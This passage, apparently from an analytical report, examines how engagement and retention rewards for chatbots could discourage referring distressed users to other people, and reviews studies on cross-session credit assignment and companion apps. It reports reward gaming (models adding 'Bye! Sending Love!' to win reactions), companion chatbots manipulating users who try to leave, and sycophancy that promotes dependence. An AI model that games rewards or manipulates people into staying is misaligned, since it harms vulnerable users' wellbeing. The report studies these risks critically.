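The sessions went better even though the reward never depended on later sessions. Better information about what a user wants was enough, because it lets a model write a better next reply.

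Mehri and colleagues also tested memory, though not the effect of this training, with 19 people who each had three sessions with a chatbot. In the group that worked only on coding, the median conversation fell from 8 turns to 6 with memory and rose from 8 to 10 without it. The team counts shorter conversations as an improvement, whereas Chai tried to lengthen them. The benchmark can't measure retention, because its simulated users complete all 20 sessions whatever the chatbot does.

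Training of this kind could still reduce referrals. If the distressed user tells the chatbot to stop suggesting people to call, training rewards the chatbot for saving a note of this request, and later sessions will contain fewer referrals. This helps someone who is tired of hotline numbers, but the same note could suppress a referral she needs a month later.

Some methods do send later results back, but the credit goes to the notes. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a session in which the model writes to its memory earns the average correctness of the answers it later gives in that run. Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, train one component to decide what to save and another to decide which saved memory to use. A judge scores the decision to save immediately, and the decision earns more if the memory proves useful later:

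Reward for saving = immediate score + λ × quality of the later reply that uses the memory

Suppose the user mentions that talking to her sister calms her down. Saving this might bring an immediate reward of 0.5. If a reply that uses the memory scores 0.8 two weeks later, a λ of 0.5 would add another 0.4. The referral that led her to call her sister gets none of this credit, because a separate language model writes the replies, and this training doesn't change that model. If the user never returns, saving the memory brings no second reward.

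Even for notes saved to memory, evidence of their value is rare. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that an early note's value may not show until many sessions later, when the user asks something that depends on it. Rewarding only the answers therefore provides little information about most notes. The method instead scores the effects of each change to the memory, such as whether the model can still recover a newly added fact.

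### Reward that crosses episode boundaries

Other researchers have given credit across episodes to the behavior itself. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, from February 2026, trained models on five small games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. The model played three consecutive episodes of the same game, with the full transcript in its prompt. The reward was the number of episodes it won, and GRPO applied that score to everything the model wrote in all three. A guess that lost the first episode but revealed something useful could therefore earn credit for a win in the third.

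The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded in the third episode of two games that it hadn't trained on.

| Additional training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for separate episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Reward summed over three episodes | 55% | 59% |

All three versions could read the transcript of earlier episodes during the test, so they had the same kind of memory. But the version trained on separate episodes had never practiced using a transcript, so the comparison mixes the effect of credit with the effect of practice. Separating the two would require training a model with the transcript but rewarding it for each episode alone.

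Jiang and colleagues kept the credit rule the same and varied the memory. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, their model solved 34.8% of tasks within three attempts when it remembered only transcripts of earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it remembered only its own written reflections. The best method that trained on separate attempts solved 44.1%, so assigning credit across attempts did worse than separate training when the model had only transcripts. In MineSweeper, the model with only transcripts beat separate training, 69.5% to 55.1%. The gains from assigning credit across attempts therefore depend partly on what the model remembers, and the effect of memory varies with the task.

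*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes CORAL, a method for agents that do long web searches. The agent can save its plan and the facts it has confirmed, clear everything else from its context, and continue in a new episode. Only the last episode contains the answer. The team copied the reward for that answer to all earlier episodes, so every episode in an attempt shares one advantage, a measure of how well the attempt did compared with others on the same question. If a chatbot's sessions shared an advantage in this way, training could penalize a referral in the second session because the user left after the seventh.

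The agent first learned to imitate example searches and solutions to mathematics problems, then went through reinforcement learning on synthetic web-research questions. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, from 41.6% to 42.8%, with larger gains on harder questions. This is weak evidence about credit across episodes because the trained agent cleared its context only 0.21 times per attempt on average, so at least 79% of its attempts on the test consisted of a single episode.

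None of these methods involved users who could choose not to return. The five games always ran for three episodes, and the web agent decided when to start a new one. In Jiang and colleagues' puzzles, solving the task ended the series, and earlier solutions received more reward. A chatbot trained under that rule would do best by solving the user's problem in one visit. Training would penalize a referral for lost visits only if each further session added reward and the number of sessions depended on whether the user chose to return.

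### Noticing that customers order less

SMB Bench (Bansal and colleagues, November 2026) simulates 90 days of a wholesale business, with the model starting each morning with a fresh context and a notebook. It is the closest available test of whether a model notices that its own decisions are driving customers away. In quarters where customers react to short deliveries, the business loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. The model can preserve those orders by having the missing goods bought locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

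In 21.4% of the 323 quarters described earlier, the models linked falling orders to their own shortfalls, and in 3.7% they then promptly protected all six customers. The second figure understates how well the models protected customers, because it excludes protection they set up at the very start. In the quarters that tested customer loss alone, Gemini 4 Argon already protected everything its customers ordered by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra protected 93.5%. But after day 14, none of the nine models increased protection clearly more than it did in matched quarters where customers didn't react.

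Some models had the information but didn't use it. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters and acted promptly in none. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch protection on until day 71. Notes could also go unsaved. The simulation rejected any entry over 4,000 bytes, and in 15 of its 54 quarters Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days without saving a note.

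The clearest success came from comparing customers. In one quarter, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of six customers on day 2. On day 10 it found that those two customers' orders had held up while the other four's had fallen by 40 to 50%, and it protected those four that morning. A chatbot that reads only one user's notes can't make this comparison.

Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with both a memory and credit across sessions. Each morning was a separate conversation, and the end-of-quarter result counted for many mornings at once. After training, the model reversed its customer protection 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. The share of cases in which its reasoning included the point that empty shelves hide demand hardly changed, from 84.7% to 85.6%. Training apparently changed what the model did more than what it noticed, although this measure concerned stock, not customer loss.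 A few episodes may account for much of the earlier figure of 5.8, because in its worst quarter the untrained model misread one order for onions and issued 31 commands to withdraw protection within two days.

The analogy with a chatbot is loose. The customers were businesses, and those that received short deliveries usually kept placing smaller orders, so the decline appeared in the records. Bansal and colleagues also chose situations in which ignoring the problem would cost most of the simulated stores a measurable amount, and a chatbot's losses from a few referrals could be much harder to detect. The model was told to earn a profit, so keeping customers was part of its job. A chatbot is normally told to help the user, and someone who calls her sister and doesn't come back may have received the help she needed.

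## Rewards that span sessions and how credit is assigned

A company can also deliberately include later sessions in the reward. Video and image apps have done this for several years, and at least one maker of companion chatbots reports doing it too. This reward penalizes a referral that makes the user return less often, provided the training method can attribute the missed visits to the referral.

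### Adding up later sessions

Let r₀ be the reward that a reply earns in its own session, such as its rating, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards from the user's later sessions. Training then tries to raise the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ now applies once per session, and a session that never takes place adds nothing. If each later session is worth w and the user comes back n times,

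G = r₀ + w(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

In the breakup example, reply A (the referral) starts at 0.70 and is followed by 6 later sessions, while reply B starts at 0.66 and is followed by 10. Without discounting, B overtakes A once w exceeds 0.01. Discounting raises that threshold, and how much depends on when the lost visits would have happened. The middle column of the table assumes that everyone comes back exactly 6 times after A and 10 times after B. The last column assumes that 40 of every 100 users leave for good after A and the other 60 come back 10 times.

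| Discount per session | Threshold for w if the lost visits are the last ones | Threshold for w if 40% leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.10 |

With γ at 0.5, a loss that starts only at the seventh visit barely affects training, but training can still penalize a referral that makes people quit immediately. If referrals bring people back more often, B never overtakes A, because the later sessions add to A's lead.

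### Waiting for the visit

The most direct way to fill in the later terms is to wait until the user comes back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, did this. At each request, the system picks eight numbers that set the weights on predicted watch time, likes, follows and other reactions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. When the user next opens the app, the system records how long they were away, and it is trained to shorten these gaps.

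The discount factor is 1 within a session and 0.95 between sessions, so a gap five sessions later counts for 77% of its value. If the team had applied 0.95 to every request, the same gap would count for only 0.6%, assuming 20 requests per session.

In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, users came back after 2.001 days on average when training counted only the gap after the current session. When it also counted later gaps, with γ at 0.9, the average fell to 1.961 days. The full method added several techniques for handling the retention signal and reached 1.892 days, so the longer horizon contributed less than those techniques.

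Cai and colleagues list three difficulties that a chatbot company would also face. Events outside the app affect when people return, so the team divides the time between sessions by a predicted time to reduce the noise. Heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, so the team trains separate policies for very active and less active people. The reward arrives hours or days late, and the policy may have changed by then, so training gives less weight to choices that the current policy would make with a very different probability.

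They then compared the system with an older method of tuning the weights on live users. After about 100 days, the new system had 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily users and 0.063% higher seven-day retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports another Kuaishou test, which gave 20% of users a recommender trained on the long-term value of relationships between viewers and video creators. Weekly retention rose by 0.021%, which the paper calls highly significant at that scale. *AURO* (2023), whose method beat Cai's in a two-week live test, notes that other parts of the platform sometimes influence the retention signal.

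These gains are small partly because Kuaishou had already tuned its recommender for years, and because adjusting eight weights has a limited effect. A chatbot chooses every word, so it may have more influence on whether people return. But it also makes far more choices that could deserve credit for a return.

### Predicting the visit

A company with old conversations and a record of who came back can train a model to predict the number of later sessions from a conversation and a candidate reply. It can then add w times the prediction to the rating without waiting to see whether users return. In the breakup example, accurate predictions of 6 and 10 sessions would give the same update as counting the actual sessions.

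The episode is still a single reply, and the current user's later behavior doesn't affect the update. Training penalizes the referral because earlier users skipped visits after similar replies. The policy gradient argument doesn't rule this out, because it showed only that a user's missed visits can't affect a reward calculated before they happen.

Whether this lengthens the training horizon or only imitates a longer one depends on the predictor. Let H be the reward from later sessions and Q(s, a) its true average after reply a in conversation s. Since ∇log π depends only on s and a,

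E[∇log π(a|s) H] = E[∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a)]

So a perfect predictor gives the same average update as waiting, but with less noise, because it averages out each user's luck. Ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning relies on this too. Kuaishou's system trains a predictor of this kind, called a critic, and uses the critic's estimates to choose its weights. The critic learns from each observed gap plus its own estimate of the gaps still to come, so in practice a system that waits for visits also predicts them.

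A predictor can go out of date, though. Suppose a company trains one in January, when its chatbot's referrals are mostly stock hotline numbers and users come back 6 times after getting one. By June the referrals are warmer and more specific, and users come back 10 times. Training will keep discouraging referrals, even though they no longer reduce visits, until the company retrains the predictor on recent users.

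If the January predictor is never retrained, what users do in June can't change any update, so training only imitates a longer horizon. Regular retraining lets the chatbot's real effects on return visits influence later updates. The chatbot can learn to refer people less either way, but only a retrained predictor can pick up ways of keeping users that didn't appear in the January conversations.

### Using a shorter-term substitute

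Return visits are hard to predict, so companies often reward something that happens sooner, such as a proxy measured within the conversation. Some choose their proxy by testing which early behavior best predicts whether users return.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which infrequent users of Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images, would become regular ones. They looked at people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model to identify these people from their activity on the day between the two periods. The model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even a large company with detailed logs could predict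 lasting return only moderately well.

Saving Pins and following chains of related ones predicted that people would return, even after the team controlled for how many Pins a person had seen and for that person's usual habits. Clicking on Pins and skimming many topics also seemed to predict return before these controls, but the relationship turned negative once they were applied.

The team built three substitutes from such findings. The first credits a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, counting later ones less. The second penalizes Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. The third gives extra weight to engagement with a new interest. Pinterest tested each on its home feed with 1.5% of traffic, usually for three to four weeks.

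| Substitute | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick abandonment | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

In a separate test, crediting later saves raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.16%. Rewarding deeper sessions in this way also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. The first version of the penalty used a one-second threshold for everyone. It improved the overall figures, but retention and engagement fell among less regular users, which Pinterest fixed by lowering the threshold for those users to half a second. A chatbot company that checked only its overall return rate could miss a similar loss among newcomers.

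Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster return. They found that the median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted over five minutes, but they describe this link as observational. A referral could easily shorten a session without delaying the user's return. If a chatbot suggests that a user call her sister and she leaves after three minutes to do so, a reward for longer sessions would penalize the referral even if she came back the next day.

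Meta has chosen a chatbot reward partly for its link to retention. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared users' reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. A 10-percentage-point higher share of replies with a "Love" (heart) reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, equivalent to a chance of about 52% instead of 50%. The same difference in the share of thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

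The team trained a reward model to predict Love reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on Love increased these reactions by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28% but reduced helpfulness more. Some models learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more Love reactions.

Han and colleagues report that people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly. A kind referral followed by a goodbye might therefore score well under this reward, whereas a reward for further messages would discourage it. The link between hearts and retention doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back, since people who already like the product may both give more hearts and return more often.

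Meta's paper also lists next-day return as a possible form of feedback, but says that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Meta used retention to help select the reward, not as the reward itself. OpenAI has said it tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, but this doesn't establish whether return visits are part of its training reward.

### How many conversations a small effect takes

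A referral may change the chance of a return visit only slightly. Suppose 60% of users come back within a week after reply B and 58% after reply A. Each user either returns or doesn't, so a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.49, roughly 24 times the 0.02 gap that training is supposed to detect.

The usual formula for the number of conversations needed per reply is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

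Here p is the return rate and d is the gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.02, n is about 9,600. The comparison needs that many conversations for each reply, 19,200 in all. If only 1% of conversations offer a real choice between referring and continuing, the company has to collect about 1.9 million. Halving the gap to one percentage point would raise that to about 7.7 million.

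These figures assume that the chatbot gives each reply half the time. If it refers users 95% of the time, reply B is rare and the comparison takes about 10 million conversations. A model that already refers users consistently therefore produces little data on what happens when it doesn't.

Even 10 million conversations isn't many for a large service. If each of the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries had one conversation a week, collecting 1.9 million conversations would take about 24 minutes, plus a week to see who came back. A company of that size would therefore have enough data to learn the average effect of a referral, although a small companion app might need months to collect it.

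The average effect of referrals is only part of the problem, because referrals differ. Suggesting that a user talk to her sister is different from giving her a hotline number, and a suggestion in the first reply may work differently from one in the ninth. Testing 50 kinds separately would take 96 million conversations at the same rate. The user also reads many other replies during the week, any of which may affect whether she returns. If training gives all the replies equal credit, the other replies' effects cancel out on average but still make the referral's effect harder to detect.

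A learned predictor reduces the amount of data needed by pooling similar conversations, so that evidence about one warm referral informs the estimate for the next. It can also remove predictable differences between users. If a user's past habits explain 30% of the variation in return visits, subtracting the expected part cuts the required number from 9,600 to about 6,700. Chai's experience suggests that more data keeps improving such models. Irvine and colleagues trained a model on 24 million replies to predict whether users would continue. Using it to choose replies made conversations about 50% longer, and the benefit was still growing. But most replies in a long session are followed by another message that the model can learn from, while a predictor of return visits gets only one outcome for the whole session.

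### Why referred users differ from the rest

More data can't fix a biased comparison. Chatbots mostly refer people who are in trouble, and these people may return more or less often than others for reasons unrelated to the reply. Suppose there are 1,000 users, half in severe distress and half in mild distress, and a referral has no effect on return visits.

| Distress | Users | Referred | Return within a week, after either reply |
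|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 70% |

Of the 500 referred users, 230 (46%) return, compared with 320 (64%) of the 500 others. In a simple comparison, referrals would appear to reduce returns by 18 percentage points, nine times the gap in the sample-size example, even though their true effect is zero. If people in severe distress returned more often than others, referrals would appear to increase returns instead.

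Random sampling partly protects credit assignment from hidden differences between users. A chatbot draws each reply at random from the probabilities it assigns, so two users who send the same conversation may get different replies by chance, and their hidden traits don't affect which reply each one gets. A policy gradient that uses each user's observed return visits is therefore unbiased. Bias enters when someone compares different conversations without accounting for how likely each was to produce a referral.

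If the company records those probabilities, it can correct for them by weighting each user by one divided by the probability of the reply they got. In the example, each severely distressed user who got a referral counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each mildly distressed one as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted return rate is then 55% with or without a referral, and the false gap disappears. The correction becomes very noisy when a reply is rare, because a few users get very large weights. It fails when the chatbot always refers people in a certain situation.

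A company could also deliberately randomize whether the chatbot refers a user elsewhere. That would be hard to justify for suicidal users, so most such data would come from milder cases like the breakup.

Predictors help with confounding only if they have the right information. If the chatbot is given notes from earlier sessions but the predictor is given only the last few messages, a referral may be a sign of distress that the predictor can't otherwise detect. The predictor would then give referrals a low score because of the people who usually receive them, and training would discourage even referrals that don't reduce visits. Training the predictor on randomized replies removes this error.

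*Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that could have the same problem. Its model learns from logs which recommendations preceded which totals of clicks and return visits. To make a recommendation, it takes high targets for both totals and produces a list that would fit them. A second component sets the balance between clicks and return visits for each user. But the model mainly receives a user's earlier clicks as input, so it may imitate recommendations given to people who would have come back anyway.

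On three public datasets, the method's retention score was 0.7%, 1.2% and 5.6% higher than the best earlier method's. Liu and colleagues mark many of their accuracy gains as statistically significant, but none of these retention gains. The score also measures how closely the recommendations resemble logged ones that preceded return visits, so the study doesn't show that anyone would return more often.

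In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Rastogi and colleagues make credit assignment easier by reducing the number of choices that need credit. They first use plentiful short-term feedback to train a small family of policies, for example with different weights on clicks and likes. They then use scarce long-term feedback to decide which policy each kind of user gets. The system records the probability of each assignment, so it can apply the weighting described above to a handful of policies instead of countless possible texts. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, short-term data determined 49 of them, and the method needed about 98% fewer long-term observations.

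In one test, Rastogi and colleagues had simulated users, such as a child and an expert, hold five-turn conversations with a chatbot, and a judge model rated each conversation as a whole. Setting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness separately for each type of user produced better conversations than using one setting for all. In a simulation based on Kuaishou data, the method kept return rates high but got somewhat fewer clicks. They did not report a test on live users.

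A chatbot company could train four versions that differ in how strongly they encourage another message, assign them to users at random, and learn which version brings back which kinds of users. People who come late at night in distress might then get the version that least often refers them elsewhere. This could happen even if referrals had no effect on return visits, because that version might also be warmer or remember more.

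### Kaon's companion models

Kaon AI makes entertainment apps, including Emochi and FlowGPT, that generate personalized stories and characters. GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment* reports that the company has raised $60 million over several funding rounds. Kaon AI says in its press release *Where Deep Computer Science Meets Mainstream Culture* (2026) that more than two million people use Emochi every day, for an average of 150 minutes. Its research arm, Kaon Labs, wants models to learn from corrections, follow-up questions and even silence.

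Kaon AI's undated post *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning* describes the training method. The reward combines reading time, whether the user keeps chatting and whether the user comes back. The discount on future rewards depends on the actual time between events and is calculated differently for gaps within a session and gaps between sessions. The Chinese version includes a sample training record in which reply A is better immediately, while reply B is better five turns later and for return visits. One field records whether the user came back the next day.

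The company gives these results for one experiment, which it calls representative.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | +22.7% (± 1.6) |
| Time spent chatting | +22.5% (± 1.4) |
| New users back on day 1 | +5.9% (± 2.3) |
| New users back on day 3 | +9.2% (± 3.3) |
| New users back on day 7 | +14.6% (± 3.9) |

These are the company's own figures, and it didn't publish the number of users or details of the comparison model. The post also refers to a system with tens of millions of daily users, far more than the two million in the press release, and doesn't name the products involved. The size of the gains is plausible, because Chai reported a 30.3% rise in 30-day retention from choosing replies by predicted behavior within conversations. But Chai's result also means that the gains may not have come from the return signal. Kaon also changed several parts of the reward together,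 and it did not report referrals.

Kaon's first reward model had trouble separating the quality of a reply from the engagement of the user. When someone was highly engaged early in a conversation, the model gave later replies high scores even as they got worse. Kaon then compared two points in the same session, such as a tenth reply that the user skimmed and a twentieth that the user read slowly, which raised seven-day retention by 2.3%. But both replies come before the same next visit or absence, so comparing them can't show which one affected whether the user came back. To learn what affects return visits, Kaon has to compare different sessions, where differences between users matter again.

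Kaon AI also tries not to penalize natural endings. Its system looks for farewells, finished stories and completed goals, and treats only abrupt departures as failures. It should not penalize the referral if the distressed user writes that she is calling her sister now and says goodnight, but it may count her departure as a failure if she makes the same call without saying anything first.

Suppose the reward falls by 0.2 when a session ends right after a reply and rises by 0.2 when the user returns the next day. Suppose 50% of users leave right after reply A and 20% after reply B, and 60% of those who leave say goodbye. Of all users shown A, 40% return the next day, compared with 55% of those shown B.

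| What the reward includes | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| Rating and a penalty for every ending | 0.600 | 0.620 |
| Rating and a penalty for abrupt endings only | 0.660 | 0.644 |
| The same, plus the reward for a visit the next day | 0.740 | 0.754 |

The referral again scores higher than the alternative when natural endings are excluded, but the reward for return visits makes it score lower. Kaon describes the exclusion as applying to the penalty for leaving. To protect the referral fully, the company would also have to ignore the lack of a return visit when someone has left with a good plan for getting help.

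How the system treats a referral also depends on the kind of chatbot. When a long conversation fails, the system checks a limited number of earlier turns and assigns most of the blame to those that changed the conversation's direction and broke its consistency, for instance through a shift in the character's personality. A chatbot playing a pirate captain or a jealous boyfriend in a story probably can't recommend a counselor without breaking character, as a general assistant can, so the system could well identify the referral as the turn that ruined the conversation. The published formula doesn't quite match this description, because as written it assigns less blame to larger changes of direction.

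Kaon has some safeguards. Reading time adds to the reward only if the reply passes a separate quality measure. Formulaic comforting lowers the score, so a version of reply B that only repeated soothing phrases would lose points. Kaon also monitors padding, complaints and requests for a new reply, and it withdraws a model if people spend more time but return less often. None of these checks would catch a model that raised both time and return visits by referring fewer people to others.

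## What is known about referrals in practice

In the breakup example, the company loses four later sessions because of the referral. That number is invented, and a real referral could even increase later sessions. No published trial, survey or analysis of chat logs appears to have compared how often users return after a referral with how often they return after a similar reply without one.

### How a referral could change return visits

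A referral could reduce visits because the sister or counselor helps and the user needs the chatbot less, or because the user feels dismissed and leaves. It could also increase visits, because good advice makes the user trust the chatbot with the next problem, or because she comes back to report how the call went. These effects can all occur at once, and their balance probably depends on how the chatbot words the referral. The table gives invented figures for 100 users who get a stock hotline number and 100 who get a warm suggestion to call a sister. In this example, every user comes back 10 times after reply B, which continues the conversation.

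| Reaction | Later sessions | Users, stock referral | Users, warm referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels dismissed and leaves | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Gets help elsewhere and needs the chatbot less | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Trusts the chatbot more or reports back | 14 | 10 | 35 |
| No effect | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Average later sessions | | 7.6 | 10.1 |

Suppose raters give both referrals 0.70 and reply B 0.66, and each later session adds 0.02. The stock referral (the hotline number) then scores 0.852, reply B 0.860 and the warm referral (the call to the sister) 0.902. Training on a reward that spans sessions would slightly discourage the stock referral and encourage the warm one. If people instead came back 10 times after a referral and only 6 times after reply B, the rewards would be 0.90 and 0.78, and the expected update toward the referral would be 0.03, three times as large as with ratings alone.

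Interviews show that most of the reactions in the table do occur. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most disliked the chatbots' safety measures, such as scripted warnings and redirections to professionals. One 18-year-old described the experience as rejection, like losing the last chance to talk to someone. Another began avoiding topics that might set off a warning. A third told the chatbot that a crisis line hadn't helped, then got into a repetitive argument with it.

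Others combined the chatbot with human help. A 60-year-old man said it had made him more comfortable seeing a therapist, and he then used it to prepare for his sessions. Another participant's chatbot suggested talking to her therapist whenever things got too dark, and she credited the chatbot with getting her through a series of losses. These accounts can't show which reaction is more common. Siddals and colleagues also recruited people who had used chatbots for mental health support, so their sample could easily miss anyone who quit on the first evening after getting a hotline number.

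### The nearest measurements of return visits

If people and chatbots can meet the same need, more human contact should reduce chatbot use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the reverse, whether using chatbots less increases human contact. The experiment randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, even though most participants had used AI for practical tasks. This suggests that chatbots displace some human contact, but it doesn't show that human contact displaces chatbot use. Testing that would require an experiment that increases human contact and then counts chatbot sessions.

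Survey evidence fits the idea that chatbots substitute for human support, but it is weaker. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people with less human support are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. These people may differ from others in many ways besides the size of their social circle.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. By the follow-up survey, 108 of them had stopped using it. Those who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, with nearly twice the odds for each step up the intensity scale. Neither using the app for companionship nor disclosing personal information was clearly associated with continuing. The reported predictors don't include whether a character had suggested talking to someone else.

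A randomized trial can also measure whether people choose to keep using a chatbot after the trial ends. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. Afterwards, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued the activity, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. So daily use of a companion chatbot doesn't automatically create a habit. A similar trial could randomly vary whether the chatbot suggests other sources of help in everyday situations, then record who keeps using it.

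Whether referrals drive users away is harder to judge from commercial events. In October 2025, OpenAI was worried about how users were taking to the safer ChatGPT, but referrals were only one possible reason. Gizmodo lists several other changes from that period, including less flattering language, parental controls and nudges during very long conversations, any of which could have affected how people felt about the product.

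### How people rate replies that involve others

Ordinary RLHF depends on ratings, but nobody seems to have published user ratings for otherwise identical replies with and without a referral.

The closest evidence is about flattery in conversations about conflicts with other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a live experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot that took their side. Compared with participants who talked to a less agreeable version, they rated its replies 0.38 points higher, rated their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher, and were 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. However, a flattering chatbot can still refer users to other people, for example by taking the user's side against an ex-boyfriend and suggesting they call a sister.

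Ratings also change with experience. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait without changing its instructions. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

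In the first session, users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Users liked moderate warmth best and rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful. Giving the model access to earlier chats did not change these ratings.

Attachment developed differently, as the relationship-seeking versions made users about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more intent on seeking AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such behavior later. If raters prefer reply B because it feels closer, a rating after one conversation may exaggerate its advantage. But the study scheduled its sessions, so it can't show which version people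 would have returned to on their own, and it didn't vary referrals.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

A successful referral often ends with the user saying goodbye, for example to call her sister, and the chatbot's reply can make leaving easier or harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps reply to goodbyes.

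They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish, 11.8% in an earlier study of loneliness, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. If Kaon's exemption for natural endings relied on farewells alone, it would therefore miss many of those endings.

For the audit, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

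De Freitas and colleagues found six tactics that companion chatbots use when a user says goodbye. The companion may suggest that the user is leaving too soon ("premature exit") or that it will suffer if they go ("emotional neglect"). It may demand an answer ("emotional pressure to respond") or hint at something worth staying for ("fear of missing out"). It may also describe holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm ("physical or coercive restraint"), or carry on as if the user had not said goodbye.

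They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative answer, after which they were free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages per user | Intention to quit the app |
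|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. All five tested tactics kept people in the conversation longer. After the fear-of-missing-out message, they stayed an average of 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained part of that message's effect, and anger explained part of the extra writing after all five. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

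Rewarding further messages would favor restraint over a neutral goodbye, but restraint also produced the strongest intention to quit, so the reward would work against retention. Fear of missing out is more worrying because it had by far the largest effect on messages and no measurable effect on the intention to quit. However, participants were imagining a fictional app, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone returned to a real one.

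### Tests of whether chatbots point users to other people

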